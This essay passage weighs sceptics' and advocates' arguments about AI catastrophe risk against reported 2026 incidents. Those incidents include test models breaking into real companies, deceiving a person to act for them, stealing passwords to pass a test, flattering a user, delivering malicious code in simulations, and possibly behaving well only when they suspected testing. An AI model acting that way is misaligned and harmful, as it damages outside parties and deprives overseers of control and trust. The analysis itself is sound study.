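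A warning also has to work every time. Suppose that over a decade people make 100 decisions about what a powerful AI can reach, each with a 1 per cent chance of a disastrous mistake. The chance of at least one such mistake is 63 per cent. If memories of *The Terminator* halve the chance of a mistake each time, the total falls to 39 per cent. The film would have done a great deal of good without making disaster implausible. (The numbers are invented, but Anthropic alone had more than 141,000 test runs to check.)

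Lowry's argument also becomes weaker if too many people accept it. A film makes people careful only while they think something like its plot could happen. If officials conclude from columns like his that Skynet is nothing to worry about, they have less reason to take care. Lowry partly avoids this problem because he wants safeguards on nuclear weapons and biological laboratories as AI improves, though mainly against criminals and terrorists.

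In his best argument, which doesn't depend on the film, Lowry says he finds it hard to see how a hostile AI without a body would kill everyone. It would have to act in the physical world, and people could presumably unplug or contain it. People who warn about AI risk should explain how this could happen, and the break-ins don't show how. But in the break-ins, a program without a body tried to get people to act for it, and a person refused. AISI's staff in effect unplugged it, but only after they noticed the problem, and the other companies had not noticed it. Lowry himself mentions in brackets that Skynet attacked because people had tried to deactivate it.

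### Terminators and regulators

Steven Greenhut's *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (R Street Institute, 2026) has the most dismissive headline of the three columns, though its text is less dismissive than the other two. Greenhut found his conversations with an AI agent "downright creepy". It praised his judgment until he asked it to stop, then turned harsh, and it refused to correct a mistake about a book even after he said he had written the book. He cites a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that counted 1,664 incidents in 2026 in which people lost control of an AI system. He compares the report to the scene just before Skynet becomes self-aware.

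The headline is an argument from resemblance, and the word "yet" undermines much of it. Greenhut's best argument is that governments that struggle to modernise the computers at the Department of Motor Vehicles have no way to control systems that even their makers don't understand. He expects new laws to produce lawsuits and protect big companies from small competitors.

He may be right that such laws would do more harm than good, but that is no reason to think the danger is small. If neither the makers nor the government can control these systems, a catastrophe is more likely, and "chill" is an odd conclusion to draw. His count of incidents doesn't show that the danger is large either, since one of them was an AI inserting fake messages from a user into a conversation. A thousand cases like that are evidence that minor failures are common, but little evidence of how often a failure could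 become a disaster.

### The industry's story

Philip Ball has thought most about where the story comes from. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. In his later essay for *Prospect*, he argues that the industry has exploited a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He thinks the industry now believes the myth itself. He says the real counter-argument is about this framing, not probabilities.

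This is the most careful form of the origin reading. It is a good reason to ask Hubinger how he arrived at his figure, which seems to Ball to have no basis. But it can't show that the figure is too high, and anyone who claims that extinction is unlikely has to discuss probabilities.

The incidents don't fit well with the theory that the AI industry promotes its own danger. A government institute discovered one of them. Anthropic's first account made its models look less misaligned than its second did, though a company selling fear would have had good reason to publish the more frightening version first. Ball could answer that the second account supports slower, coordinated AI development, which Anthropic has long wanted and which might suit a company already among the leaders.

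Ball also uses the selection argument, but applies it to journalists instead of screenwriters. Claims of doom attract more clicks than claims that AI is a useful tool. Break-ins also attract more clicks than uneventful runs, and a newspaper reader who hears only about the ten bad runs at AISI will get a false impression. Correcting that impression requires counting the 112 uneventful runs too. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million records and found no further case as serious as the four it had reported. Bad cases are rare overall, but they were not rare for one model on one difficult exercise.

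Ball's strongest point is that calling a program a rogue makes it easier to forget that a company set up the test badly. Reporters wrote that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue", as if it were a killer. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball quotes, says instead that OpenAI lacked proper security, had turned off the safeguards and had left the model a route to the internet. Ball writes that OpenAI's staff could have switched the model off at any time "had they been paying attention".

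But this explanation, like LeCun's complaint about the sandboxes, should worry anyone who gives it, because we can't rely on staff who aren't paying attention to switch off something more dangerous. The break-ins also required both poor security and a misaligned model, since the same open connection would have done no harm if the model had used it only to download tools.

When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the OpenAI break-in. Ball thinks the interviewer should have replied, "so that's it?" The question is fair, because a model that steals passwords to pass a test is far from one that can kill everybody. How much the break-ins should change people's minds depends on what they expected beforehand.

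### Expecting to be persuaded

In his 2023 essay "Predictable updating about AI risk", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that if you expect to become more worried once you see the evidence, and you think you will probably see it, you should already be more worried. He thinks people often break this rule because they can follow an argument about AI without feeling that it concerns the real world, until they see a system that makes it vivid.

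The rule follows from probability theory. Your estimate today should equal the average of the estimates you might hold later, weighted by how likely you think each one is. Suppose that in June 2026 a sceptic put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 per cent, and said he would raise it to 20 per cent if an AI broke into a real company without anyone telling it to. If he thought a break-in had an even chance of happening, his estimate should already have been at least 10 per cent, half of 20, even if he would have lowered it to zero without a break-in. He could consistently say 2 per cent only if he thought the chance of a break-in was 10 per cent or less.

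If he did think that, the July break-ins should have surprised him, and he should now say 20 per cent. He can stay at 2 per cent only if he expected break-ins all along and was never reassured by their absence.

Carlsmith's rule applies only to changes of mind that the evidence would justify. Someone who knows that a horror film will frighten her has no reason to raise her estimate of the danger in advance. Some of the alarm in September 2026 may also have been fear that the evidence didn't justify. Ball points out that Coxon and Hubinger repeated what others had been saying for years, so a reader whose estimate jumped because of their posts should ask whether they gave her any new evidence.

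The rule also limits how far the incidents should raise an advocate's estimate of the risk. Suppose an advocate put the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent and was 90 per cent sure that something like these break-ins would happen by now. If the break-ins raise his estimate to 52 per cent, a summer without them would have had to lower it to 32 per cent. The more confidently he predicted them, the less they should raise his estimate. An advocate who becomes much more worried after every incident, but no less worried in the quiet months between, is making the sceptic's mistake in reverse.

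These incidents should change some specific beliefs more than the overall estimate. Zador and LeCun expected machines without evolved drives to serve the goals we set. Mythos 5 did pursue its goal, but it deceived a stranger to do so. A sceptic should now be slower to assume that a model without a will of its own will stay within bounds, or that its operators will notice when it doesn't. An advocate should admit that none of these models is known to have had a secret long-term plan, that one gave up when it realised it was harming a real company, and that several attacks used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. The model that gave up is a weaker example than it looks, though, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

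Tests of newer models partly support both sides. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried in 60 per cent of runs, its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. This looks as if mistakes are being corrected, as LeCun predicted. But the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, so they may have behaved well only for that reason.

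By contrast, the rate rose across OpenAI's models, from none of the runs for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had reported this increase before the full comparison. Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because the model wrote in 89 per cent of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

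None of this bears directly on whether an AI could overpower humanity, or whether training will produce one that wants to stay switched on. A sceptic who doesn't want to be caught out again could say now how likely he thinks a model is to hide from its operators to avoid a shutdown, and what he would believe about the larger danger if one did.
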